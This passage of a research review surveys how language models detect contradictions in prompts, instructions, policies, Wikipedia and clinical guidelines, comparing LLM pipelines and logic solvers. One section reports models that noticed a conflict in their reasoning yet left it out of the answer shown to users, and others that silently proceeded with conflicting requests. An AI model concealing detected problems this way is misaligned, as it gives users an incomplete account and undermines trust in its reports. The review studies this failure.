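The four models that calculated tax well almost never declined to answer a contradictory case, and in 63–76% of these cases they gave the figure for the original case. When asked to check for conflicts, the same models flagged at least three quarters of the contradictory cases and few of the original ones. A network that responded only to the topic couldn't distinguish the two versions, because both concern the same couple, year and tax.

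Sadowski and Chudziak didn't include a control that added harmless sentences to the original cases, so a model could in principle have reacted to an out-of-place sentence instead of a contradiction. But GPT-5 mini named the two conflicting facts, which makes this unlikely as a general explanation.

Some of the missed conflicts may not be conflicts. The models flagged 30–59% of the cases where a taxpayer has a child but "no dependents". Those statements can both be true, since a child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests of age and support. Without these 21 cases, the four accurate models would have flagged 86–89% of the remaining cases.

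It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helped. The first four models in the table reason before answering by default, and the last two answer directly. The reasoning models were much better at arithmetic but no more cautious about contradictions. However, the two groups differ in other ways, and the direct-answer models had to produce a tax bill without writing out the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 43.2% of the conflicting cases unanswered, the most of any model, which Sadowski and Chudziak attribute to general uncertainty. Uncertainty probably explains part of this, since the model also left 16.5% of the original cases unanswered, but the higher rate on conflicting cases suggests that it reacted to some of the conflicts as well.

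The results don't show whether the models failed to check for contradictions or found them but didn't report them. The answer format allowed only a number or "null", and the study didn't record any reasoning. A model could have noticed both statements about Alice and Bob and judged one of them a mistake, but had no way to report it. Models behaved differently when Sadowski and Chudziak removed a necessary figure, such as Alice's income. They left 27–92% of those cases unanswered and almost never returned the original tax bill. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas a contradiction leaves a usable value at every step.

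A second call to the same model, checking for contradictions, largely corrected the failure, whichever kind it was. The researchers discarded the tax figure if this check reported a contradiction, which raised the share of conflicting cases left unanswered to 70–83% across all six models. Accuracy on the original cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Solving each case three times and looking for disagreement caught only 11–35% of the conflicts, so the gain seems to have come from the new question rather than the extra computation. However, most of the models ran at settings that minimise random variation, which makes disagreement between repeated answers less likely.

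*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) reports a similar gap for flawed premises in general. The fifteen LLMs tested rarely pointed out the flaws unprompted, but GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found 73–78% of them when told to check.

### Instructions that cannot all be followed

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses conflicts between requirements, so they are closer to the rule conflicts in policies and guidelines. The benchmark has 100 detailed writing requests, each with seven to nine extra requirements that clash with it. In one example, an email to a software developer must contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. It must open with "I hope this message finds you well" and also with an apology.

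He and colleagues first asked 18 LLMs whether each request contained conflicting requirements. They added conflicts to the original requests, one at a time, and mixed the altered versions with the originals. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1, at 91.5%, followed by Claude-4.5-Sonnet at 87.3%. GPT-4o scored 84.9%. Most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did about as well as random guessing (49.4%) or worse, with Llama-3.2-1B at 32.9%.

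The researchers then gave some of these models the conflicting requests to carry out. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude-4.5-Sonnet mentioned a conflict most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked the user to clarify in 36% and chose a resolution itself in 9%. DeepSeek-R1, which had been the best at detecting conflicts, also mostly wrote the text without comment. In the email example, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary email, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet listed both conflicts and asked which version the user wanted.

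Models could therefore detect most of these conflicts but rarely raised them. For some models, how often they did so depended on the number of conflicts in the request. Claude-3.5-Sonnet acknowledged conflicts in 32% of requests with one or two and in 64% of requests with five or six. When models ignored a conflict, they were more likely to follow the later requirement.

The models asked for clarification far more often when He and colleagues told them to check for conflicts first and ask about any they found. GPT-4o did so for 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but also for 40% of requests with no conflict. For Claude-3.5-Sonnet, the figures were 82% and 28%.

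These false alarms also make the strong detection scores less impressive. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's F1 was 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict, the score a model would get by catching all 100 conflicts but wrongly flagging 26 of the 100 original requests. As with the handbook of 1,000 statements, false alarms at this rate would far outnumber real conflicts if few requests contained one. A model that proceeds with the email without raising a conflict may miss a real one, but it also avoids asking the user many unnecessary questions.

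### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Neither the tax study nor *ConInstruct* examined a model's written reasoning, so they can't show whether a model failed to look for the conflict or found it and didn't report it. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning and the answer separately, but it studied conflict between a supplied document and the model's own knowledge, not between two statements in the prompt.

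One study used exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. For each question, an LLM wrote a document that confidently argued for a wrong answer. One question concerns a man with a stab wound whose symptoms point to fluid pressing on his heart. The right treatment is to drain that fluid, but the document recommends draining the chest cavity.

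The multiple-choice part of the study also included two older sets of questions. Each model read the document, chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses pointed it out. GPT-5.4 did so most often. On most sets of questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer. The prompt didn't specify whether to answer from the document or from general knowledge, so some of these responses may reflect a reasonable reading of the task.

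Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, so they clearly failed to report some conflicts they had detected. Claude Sonnet 5, however, flagged far more conflicts in the justification than in the reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what a model has detected.

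Luo and colleagues also placed the documents in realistic requests. A user might want help expanding personal study notes on chest wounds or updating an emergency department's treatment protocol. The models flagged conflicts about equally often in both situations, although an error in the protocol could kill someone. The documents' plausibility mattered much more. The five models rated each document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (in line with established knowledge). They flagged nearly all the documents with the lowest average rating but only about a quarter of those with the highest.

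Those most plausible documents probably show a failure to look rather than a failure to report. The models tended to rate these documents as true, even though the same models had answered the underlying questions correctly. They had the relevant knowledge but apparently didn't use it while reading a persuasive article.

### Evidence on whether models represent the conflict

The strongest evidence for a failure to represent conflict comes from small models that miss it even when asked. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked 18 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters to label pairs of sentences as entailment or contradiction. Seven models recognised no contradictions, five more recognised under 1%, and only two recognised at least half.

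Llama-3.2-1B missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the labels are doubtful. If Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, Alice can still be next to Charlie, for example at a small round table. But the model also failed on all 2,869 pairs like "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice", which clearly conflict.

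Yuan and Vlachos then tried to repair the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The model now labeled every pair it had been missing a "contradiction". But when they applied the same vector to entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model called many of those contradictions too. The vector had only made that label more likely, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model had detected the contradictions and just needed help reporting them.

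Wrong answers alone don't prove that a network lacks the information. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. One described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its coherent counterpart described a square drawn inside a circle. The model labelled half of the direct contradictions as paradoxes, but a probe trained on its activations just before the answer separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used only the statement's words or its length reached at most 0.54.

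So even a small model's activations can contain information about coherence that word choice doesn't explain. But the study is small, and Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between the two groups. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe for mostly logical contradictions beat word overlap by less, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.66.

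Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used probes to separate what seven open models detect from what they report. They gave the models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which either lacked information or contained a contradiction. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.87, and a second predicted whether the model would label it solvable, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.94. When they added a hint that the problem might be unsolvable, only the second probe's prediction changed in 19–55% of cases, and only the first's changed in 7–18%. They conclude that hints mainly affect what a model reports.

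This fits the gap between solving and checking in the tax study, but the probes read activations while the models were writing their solutions, so the probes may have picked up clues from the text already written. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did in the usual set-up.

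Its own test removes such clues. A model reads a list of an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, then judges whether the position is correct without writing out any steps. With short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, so the activations held information that the output didn't fully show. With long paths, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.54. The model could identify what the question was about in both cases, but it couldn't track the longer path without writing. Similarly, a conflict that takes several inferences to uncover may be missing from a model's activations, and so undetectable, until the model has written out the steps.

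## Searches for contradictions in real document collections

An organisation looking for conflicts in its own policies has no list of suspicious pairs of clauses to start from. One local government's HR policies contain 1,755 clauses, which form 1,755 × 1,754 / 2 = 1,539,135 pairs. A checker that compared them all and wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would raise about 1,500 false alarms, compared with 100 known conflicts.

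Sami and colleagues tested their CLASH system on these policies. In their tests, GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds. At that speed it could judge all 1.5 million in under three days, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than false alarms.

A model given the whole collection in one prompt still has to compare the claims with one another. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks. Ten of them require comparing documents with one another, such as listing all the contradictory claims in a set taken from medical abstracts. On those ten, the average score fell from 0.851 to 0.511 as the input grew from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the twelve tasks that need only one pass through the documents, it fell from 0.910 to 0.788. In the contradiction task, the same increase in length raises the number of claims from 56 to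 762 and the number of pairs from 1,540 to 289,941. A larger model might do better, but the number of pairs would grow just as fast.

Designers therefore start with a similarity search. Conflicting clauses usually share a topic, so the search can discard most of the harmless pairs even though it can't judge whether two clauses conflict. CLASH's search leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2% of the total. At one false alarm per thousand pairs, a checker would raise only about 31 false alarms, although it is more likely to make mistakes on similar clauses than on random ones.

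### How CLASH narrows the search

CLASH first splits the documents into clauses, roughly one per sentence. An LLM then writes a sentence of context to put in front of each clause, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. For "The supervisor shall approve all requests", the added sentence is "Establishes supervisor approval requirement for vacation leave requests".

An embedding model then encodes each clause together with its added sentence, and the system looks up the 50 nearest clauses by cosine similarity. Sami and colleagues also tested the method on a second collection, 43 HR policies from the University of South Florida, which has parallel rules for faculty, administrators and temporary staff. They report that the added sentences raised the share of these policies' conflicts found in the top 20 results from 74% to 98%. On the local-government policies, that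 share rose only from 80% to 81%, though the share found in the top five rose from 54% to 60%.

The next step reorders the results. For each clause, an LLM writes another clause that would contradict it. If the original is "Employees are not permitted to schedule leave during their final two weeks", the new clause leaves out the "not". The system averages each candidate's similarity to the original and to the new clause, and keeps the 25 candidates with the highest averages. A clause that contradicts the original should agree with the new one. Because the LLM has already worked out what would contradict the original, the embedding model only has to find agreement, which it does much better than finding conflict. On the local-government policies, reordering raised the share of conflicts in the top 20 from 81% to 88%.

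A small, cheap LLM, GPT-5 mini, then reads the surviving pairs in batches and keeps any that might conflict. This screen is deliberately permissive. It left 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 known conflicts. In the last step, a stronger LLM judges each pair separately. The prompt includes each clause with the five clauses before it and the five after it in the source document.

### Judging pairs with and without their surroundings

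To measure the effect of the surrounding text, Sami and colleagues also had the models judge the same candidates from the two clauses alone. They included DeBERTa, an NLI classifier, for comparison. The table gives results for the local-government policies.

| Model | Clauses alone: conflicts found | Clauses alone: false alarms | Clauses alone: F1 | With context: conflicts found | With context: false alarms | With context: F1 |
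|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 29 | 0.771 | 76 | 5 | 0.840 |
| Mistral Large | 77 | 48 | 0.684 | 71 | 19 | 0.747 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 74 | 31 | 0.722 | 69 | 14 | 0.754 |
| Phi-4 | 92 | 214 | 0.453 | 65 | 9 | 0.747 |
| DeBERTa | 62 | 41 | 0.611 | – | – | – |

Context removed most of the false alarms. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, had accepted every candidate when given only the clauses. In the university's policies, context prevented mistakes about whom a rule applies to. A rule for faculty can't conflict with a rule for staff, yet such pairs made up 15.4% of the candidates from the similarity search and 19.8% of those that passed GPT-5 mini's screen. Almost none of the final false alarms were such pairs.

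The table's false-alarm counts may be somewhat low, because they leave out wrong pairs that include a clause from one of the known conflicts. These made up 184 of the 490 candidates, and a human reviewer would still have to read any that a verifier accepted.

Context explains only part of CLASH's advantage over NLI, although Sami and colleagues attribute CLASH's advantage to it. DeBERTa was given only the clauses and scored 0.611, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.771 under the same conditions and 0.840 with context. The stronger model therefore accounts for 16 of the 23 points between 0.611 and 0.840, and context for the other 7. On the university's policies, context accounts for 16 of the 40 points between them.

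The right amount of context also varies. Five clauses on each side cut Llama-4-Maverick's false alarms on the university's policies only from 46 to 44. Ten clauses on each side raised its F1 there from 0.607 to 0.750, but the same change lowered its F1 on the local-government policies from 0.754 to 0.693. Letting a model search for more context worked worse than giving it a fixed amount. An agent with search tools scored at best 0.690 on the local-government policies and 0.731 on the university's, while GPT-5.1 with fixed context scored 0.840 and 0.869. Sami and colleagues suggest that the extra material gave the model irrelevant reasons to explain away real conflicts.

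Even the fixed context seems to have had some of this effect, since all four LLMs found fewer of the local-government conflicts with it than without it. Of the 24 conflicts missed in all with GPT-5.1, the search and the screen lost 8, and GPT-5.1 rejected the other 16, mostly on the grounds that the two clauses covered different situations. Conflicts across documents were the hardest to find. The verifiers found 82–94% of the conflicts within a single local-government policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies.

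### Asking about a whole document at once

A much simpler method is to give an LLM an entire document and ask for its contradictions. Sami and colleagues tried this with Mistral Large and Llama-4-Maverick, one policy at a time. The models found over 90% of the conflicts within documents, but they also reported seven or eight false contradictions for every real one, so less than 14% of what they reported was correct. Their F1 was 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for CLASH on the same conflicts.

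Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, found a milder version of the same problem. They used ContraDoc, a set of 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 documents with none. The documents average about 38 sentences. GPT-4o recognised 76.3% of the inconsistent documents but also flagged 39.9% of the consistent ones. When Tan and colleagues asked it to review its answer and change it unless it was very confident, the false alarm rate fell to 14.4%, but the share of inconsistent documents it recognised also fell, to 67.0%. The same review reduced the detection rate of a weaker model, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, from 61.6% to 26.7%.

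A correct verdict is of little use if the model can't show where the problem is. GPT-4o quoted the inconsistent sentence in only 53.6% of the inconsistent documents, so about 30% of its correct verdicts came without the right evidence. To improve this, Tan and colleagues delete the sentences the model quoted and ask again until it reports nothing more. The model then picks the sentences it considers truly inconsistent from all those it quoted. This raised the figure to 57.1%. Without the final selection it reached 63.4%, but the model quoted an average of 6.4 sentences per document instead of 2.3.

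The share of quoted sentences that were correct rose from 26.7% to 28.9%. These figures understate performance, because the model was instructed to quote sentences that contradict each other, but the answer key lists only one of them. A perfect answer that quoted both would score 50%.

Finding every contradiction is harder still. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of inconsistent documents so that each longer document had two inconsistent sentences. They ran GPT-4o several times on each one and pooled the sentences it quoted. Across these runs, the model found 39% of the inconsistent sentences, but it found both in only about 5% of the documents. If finding one had no effect on finding the other, it would have found both in about 15%, so the model probably tends to stop after finding one.

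All of these prompts ask for contradictions. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when the prompt asks only for a person's name, models leave out most of the conflicting facts planted in a long text.

### Conflicts that researchers planted

CLASH's two main tests use real policies, but Sami and colleagues wrote the 150 conflicts themselves. For each one, they picked an enforceable rule and drafted a clause that contradicts it, for example with a different deadline or a different official in charge. They then inserted the clause in the same policy or in another one. This is normal practice; in a review they cite of 46 studies of regulatory conflict, 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic.

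Planting contradictions could make the task harder or easier. A clause about leave inserted into a policy on another subject may seem to cover a different situation. Some of GPT-5.1's 16 rejections could therefore be reasonable readings, which would also help explain the poor results across documents. But a planted clause may also stand out. Banerjee and Usbeck found that GPT-4's contradictions have a recognisable style, and SparseCL had already removed human-written passages from its data because they were so easy to tell apart from GPT-4's. When Sami and colleagues put a clause into another policy, they reduced this risk by rewriting it in that policy's vocabulary. A control that hides one of the two clauses would show whether any risk remains.

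The problem is worse when an LLM writes the documents as well. For *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to generate 50 legal documents about a fictional aerospace company and add contradictions to them. Human raters noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases. But the prompt asked for direct contradictions and banned words such as "however", "although" and "may". Real policies use those words to mark exceptions, which are a common cause of false alarms in CLASH. A detector could therefore do well on *LegalWiz* without being able to handle exceptions.

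Mantravadi and colleagues also found conflicts across documents much harder to detect than conflicts within one. Their best detector selects pairs with an embedding search, then checks them with an NLI classifier and GPT-4o. When the two disagree, it uses the more confident answer. Its F1 was 0.895 within documents and 0.709 across them, while GPT-4o alone scored 0.753 and 0.469. These scores may be too high, because the test included only planted conflicts and pairs the detectors had flagged, so it left out any unplanned conflict that every detector missed.

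### Genuine conflicts in policies

Sami and colleagues also looked for conflicts that nobody had planted. They ran CLASH on the university's policies and on 27 volumes of personnel rules from the US Department of Defense, had four LLMs vote on the results, and checked the survivors by hand. They confirmed five contradictions:

- One university policy requires people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", and another requires the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form" for the same report.
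- One university regulation allows the dismissal of employees without permanent status and gives them no right to file a grievance. Another lets such employees file a grievance when somebody misapplies a regulation.
- A third university regulation gives raises only to employees in pay status, but also guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the raises they missed.
- Two Defense Department volumes set different performance ratings as the condition for a bonus.
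- One volume puts people on a reemployment list ahead of military spouses, and another requires managers to choose the spouse if he or she is among the best qualified.

The grievance rules are a good example of a partial overlap, because they conflict only when a dismissal results from a misapplied regulation. The regulation on raises is a more doubtful contradiction, because an employee who has returned from leave is in pay status again, so a manager could arguably follow both parts.

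These finds show that CLASH can discover conflicts that its designers didn't write. The share of genuine conflicts it finds is unknown, because nobody has a complete list. CLASH judges clauses in pairs, so it would probably miss most conflicts that need three clauses. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) calls these "conditional contradictions", in which two documents conflict only given a third. The clinic on Elm Street is an example. Checking every set of three among the 1,755 local-government clauses would take about 900 million comparisons.

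### Genuine conflicts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia contains far more real conflicts. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE, an LLM agent that searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions to a given fact. It alternates between searching and judging for up to ten steps. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or ask an LLM to explain an unfamiliar term. It then gives the fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 for a person to review.

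Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23, which is 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error at 99% confidence is 1.7 percentage points, but that covers only sampling error. The true rate is probably higher because CLAIRE must have missed some conflicts. About half of its flags were right, which is a good result for a search through the whole encyclopedia. In a small trial, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. The researchers had chosen the articles for this trial because they contained several inconsistencies.

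The WIKICOLLIDE benchmark consists of 955 facts that people checked with CLAIRE's help. Of these, 331 conflict with another statement on Wikipedia. More than half of the conflicts are numerical, and many of the numbers differ by only one. Direct negations and clashing alternatives make up 14.8% of the conflicts, so a search for words like "not" would miss most of them.

Some contradictions take arithmetic or several sources to detect. One article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while another gives his birth year as 1902. A third article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A reader can see the conflict only by combining two facts from different pages: the sentence comes from a seal in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and the seal dates from about 2690 BC. CLAIRE can in principle find such conflicts because it collects evidence from several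 pages before judging.

The table shows how well three systems, all using GPT-4o, did on WIKICOLLIDE's test set. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and labelling every fact consistent would give an accuracy of 59.0%.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 0.696 | 0.751 |
| One search, one judgement on all the passages | 69.0% | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| One search, separate judgement on each passage | 67.0% | 0.702 | 0.722 |

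The differences are small, so CLAIRE's repeated searching added little. The scores also depend on how Semnani and colleagues chose the facts. They started with 89,300 and discarded those for which GPT-4o mini, a weaker LLM, found no sign of a conflict. The remaining conflicts are therefore ones an LLM can detect, which makes them easier to find. But GPT-4o mini also flagged the consistent facts that remain, so false alarms are more likely than on ordinary text. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

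Many of the false alarms came from missing context. For example, the article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, while other pages say a gunsmith of that name was born in 1805. The dates don't conflict because the younger Jonathan is the older one's son. Systems also mistook rounded numbers, facts from different years and differences between two people's beliefs for contradictions.

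*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses WikiContradict, a set of contradictions tagged by Wikipedia editors, to measure how many genuine conflicts a similarity filter discards. The filter passed 84.2% of the contradictory pairs. An LLM judge given all the pairs identified 75.2% of the explicit contradictions and 53.6% of those that require reasoning. Together, the filter and the judge would catch 59.5% of the contradictions. The real figure may be a little higher, because Semnani and colleagues found that editors had already resolved many of the tagged cases.

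### What these systems are good enough for

With a strong LLM and the right surrounding text, a purely neural pipeline can reduce 1.5 million pairs to a list that one person can check in an afternoon. GPT-5.1 found 76% of the conflicts planted in the local government's policies and 86% of those planted in the university's, and roughly nine in ten of the flags that Sami and colleagues counted were correct. An organisation could use such a list to repair its policies, but an empty list wouldn't prove that they are consistent, because the systems miss too many conflicts, especially those across documents.

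More context would fix some of the remaining errors, such as the confusion between the two Brownings, but it is less likely to fix GPT-5.1's 16 rejections. The model already had the neighbouring clauses and still had to decide whether two rules could apply to the same case. Xie and Du want a solver to make that decision in clinical guidelines. A solver could do so for these policies only if a person or a model first wrote down whom each clause covers, which the clauses often don't state.

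## Direct comparisons of language models with and without a logic solver

### How the clinical pipeline compares rules

Xie and Du base their case for solvers on 12 Chinese guidelines for SGLT2 inhibitors. Specialists in diabetes, heart disease, kidney disease and geriatrics wrote them separately, and each group worries about different risks. In the diabetes guidelines, for example, the typical reason to stop the drug is a buildup of acids called ketones in the blood, while in the heart guidelines the main reason is low blood pressure.

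The pipeline keeps only drug recommendations that state both a patient group and an action. DeepSeek-V3.1, an LLM, then translates them into condition–action rules. Conditions can involve numbers, such as "eGFR below 45" (eGFR measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower is worse). The actions come from a fixed list that includes "recommend", "avoid" and "contraindicate".

For a pair of rules with opposed actions, Z3 checks whether a patient could meet both conditions or only one of them. In the earlier example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with reduced kidney function (an eGFR of 30 to 45), and another contraindicates it for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. A patient could meet both conditions, only the first, or only the second, so this is a local conflict.

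If the second condition is changed to an eGFR below 30, Z3 has to find a number *e* such that 30 ≤ *e* ≤ 45 and *e* < 30, and no such number exists. The rules no longer conflict, although their texts are more alike than before, since both now concern kidney function. If the second condition were "30 or below", the rules would conflict again, but only for patients with an eGFR of exactly 30. Such thresholds matter in practice because older guidelines often rule the drug out below 30, while newer ones have lowered the limit to 25 or 20 or dropped it for some uses.

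### Scores on 226 pairs of rules

Xie and Du tested the pipeline and four LLMs on 97 conflicts, 69 redundancies (the same advice for identical or nested groups of patients) and 60 unrelated pairs.

| System | Redundancy recall | Redundancy F1 | Conflict precision | Conflict recall | Conflict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.768 | 0.616 | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.594 | 0.558 | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
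| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.638 | 0.587 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5 | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Pipeline with Z3 | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |

The pipeline found about 87 of the 97 conflicts, and GPT-5 found about 18. DeepSeek-V3.1 does all the pipeline's translation of rules into logic, but it found only about 8 conflicts by itself. It evidently understands the rules well enough to translate most of them, so it must fail at comparing them or at deciding what counts as a conflict. This is the study's best evidence for adding a solver. DeepSeek by itself found almost as many redundancies as the pipeline did, and the pipeline did better because it raised fewer false alarms.

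The LLMs also did worse when Xie and Du included as many as eight irrelevant rules in each prompt. Z3 compares two rules at a time, so extra rules can't affect its result for a given pair.

The pipeline's scores come from uncorrected translations. One of the authors, an expert in both medicine and data science, checked 565 translated rules and accepted 80.1% of them as exact matches. Four main types of error account for 109 of the 111 faulty rules:

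- **Missing context (63 rules).** A recommendation from a section headed "Treatment for T2DM" might lack the condition that the patient has type 2 diabetes.
- **Wrong term (23 rules).** The LLM confused one SGLT2 inhibitor with another, for example, or failed to match a brand name.
- **Distorted condition (14 rules).** The LLM reversed a "less than" sign, left out an exclusion or made up a condition.
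- **Wrong action (9 rules).** "Should be considered" became "recommend", for example.

At that error rate, if errors were independent, both rules would be right in only about 64% of pairs, yet the pipeline found about 90% of the conflicts. Many of the errors therefore can't have changed the verdict. For example, a rule that has lost its diabetes condition covers too many patients, but it still overlaps with every rule it overlapped with before. It may also overlap with rules it shouldn't, which produces false alarms. The answer key may also have contributed to the high recall.

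### Why the LLMs' low scores are hard to interpret

Clinical experts made the answer key by correcting the pipeline's output. They could easily remove a false conflict, but they were less likely to notice one the pipeline had missed. If the key omits such conflicts, the pipeline's measured recall is too high.

The key also uses "conflict" broadly. Of the 97 pairs, 77 belong to categories that include "disagreements", where the two actions differ without being opposed. In one of Xie and Du's examples, a rule contraindicates metformin, another diabetes drug, when eGFR is below 30, and a second rule advises avoiding it below 45. A doctor can follow both rules by not giving metformin to anyone with an eGFR below 45. An LLM that checked whether one course of action could satisfy both rules would label them compatible, which would be wrong according to the key.

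Xie and Du attribute the LLMs' failures to the lack of a mechanism for checking whether conditions overlap. But in 37 of the 97 pairs, the conditions are equivalent. For example, one rule advises continuing an SGLT2 inhibitor and another advises stopping it, both for patients who have an eGFR below 15 or are on dialysis. GPT-5 flagged only about 18 of the 97 pairs correctly, so it missed at least 19 of these 37. Yet GPT-5 can probably detect opposite instructions for the same patients, since the closely related GPT-5.1 found 81 of 100 planted conflicts in local-government policies from the clauses alone.

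More likely, GPT-5 applied a narrower definition of conflict, which would also explain why three quarters of its flags were right. Xie and Du's appendix gives the solver's definitions in full but not the LLMs' prompts, so it is unclear whether the LLMs used the same definitions.

Local conflicts are underrepresented in the benchmark. In the full set of rules, Z3 found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts (where one rule's patients are a subset of the other's) and 37 intrinsic conflicts (where the conditions are identical). Local conflicts therefore make up about 94% of the total, although Xie and Du state 90.6%. The benchmark has only 20 of them because Xie and Du kept all the rare types and sampled the common ones.

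Many of the 2,442 may be ordinary exceptions. Guidelines recommend a drug for some patients and list its contraindications separately, and doctors understand that a contraindication normally takes priority. Fifty recommendations and fifty contraindications with unrelated conditions would produce 2,500 local conflicts by Z3's test, even if no doctor found them confusing. Xie and Du's formulas exempt pairs marked "SpecPrior", a term they don't define but which presumably means that the more specific rule takes priority. In the blood-pressure example, neither rule is more specific than the other. Flagging such pairs can still be useful because it prompts somebody to write down the priority, but an LLM that labels them compatible may be reading them as a doctor would.

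The explanation based on similarity training doesn't directly apply to these results either, because the baselines are LLMs rather than embedding models. Other studies contradict the claim that logic is the only reliable way to detect conflicts. Sami and colleagues' system, which has no solver, scored an F1 of 0.840 to 0.921 on three collections. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared two LLMs with older specialised programs on ten privacy policies. The LLMs found valid contradictions that the programs missed, though only 26.3% of the contradictions reported by the most precise LLM set-up were real.

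### Giving an LLM and a solver the same formulas

In Xie and Du's comparison, the pipeline adds medical codes, a fixed list of actions and exact definitions as well as a solver. To isolate the solver's contribution, researchers have to give the same formulas to an LLM and to Z3. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real non-disclosure agreements.

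The comparison used 610 pairs of a contract clause and a statement about it. The answer key follows strict logic, so an inference that needs an unstated assumption counts as neutral, which should favour a solver. Five LLMs labelled the pairs directly, then translated each pair into formulas. Both the solver Z3 and the LLM that wrote the formulas then judged them. The table shows accuracy. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

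| Model | LLM reading the text | LLM judging the formulas | Z3 judging the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 beat the plain LLM only when Claude wrote the formulas, and in all five cases it scored lower than the LLM did when judging the same formulas. DeepSeek's results differ most from those in the clinical study. Adding Z3 to version 3.1 raised F1 on clinical conflicts by 71 points, while adding it to version 3.2 lowered accuracy on contracts by 23 points. Drug rules with numerical thresholds are much easier to translate into logic than sentences from contracts.

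With every model, Z3 labelled fewer neutral pairs as contradictions than the plain LLM did, but it labelled more contradictions as neutral, a trade-off that the overall scores don't show. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, neutral pairs labelled as contradictions fell from 7.8% of all pairs to none, while contradictions labelled as neutral rose from 1.1% to 7.1%. Someone who wants few false alarms might therefore prefer the solver, but the plain LLM might be the better choice when missing a conflict would be a serious problem.

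Some of Z3's low scores may also reflect programs that never produced a verdict. DeepSeek got 55% of the pairs wrong, but the wrong labels that Wang and colleagues list for it cover only about 31% of the pairs. They also report faulty Z3 code as one of the main kinds of failure.

The LLMs' lead over Z3 doesn't mean that they were better at logic. Wang and colleagues found that every model sometimes gave a verdict that its formulas didn't support. An LLM can recognise the meaning of the words in a formula and supply a missing assumption to reach the right answer. Z3 can't do this. It helps when the translation is poor, but it removes the guarantee that makes a solver attractive, which is that the verdict follows from the formulas.

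### Checking a proof one step at a time

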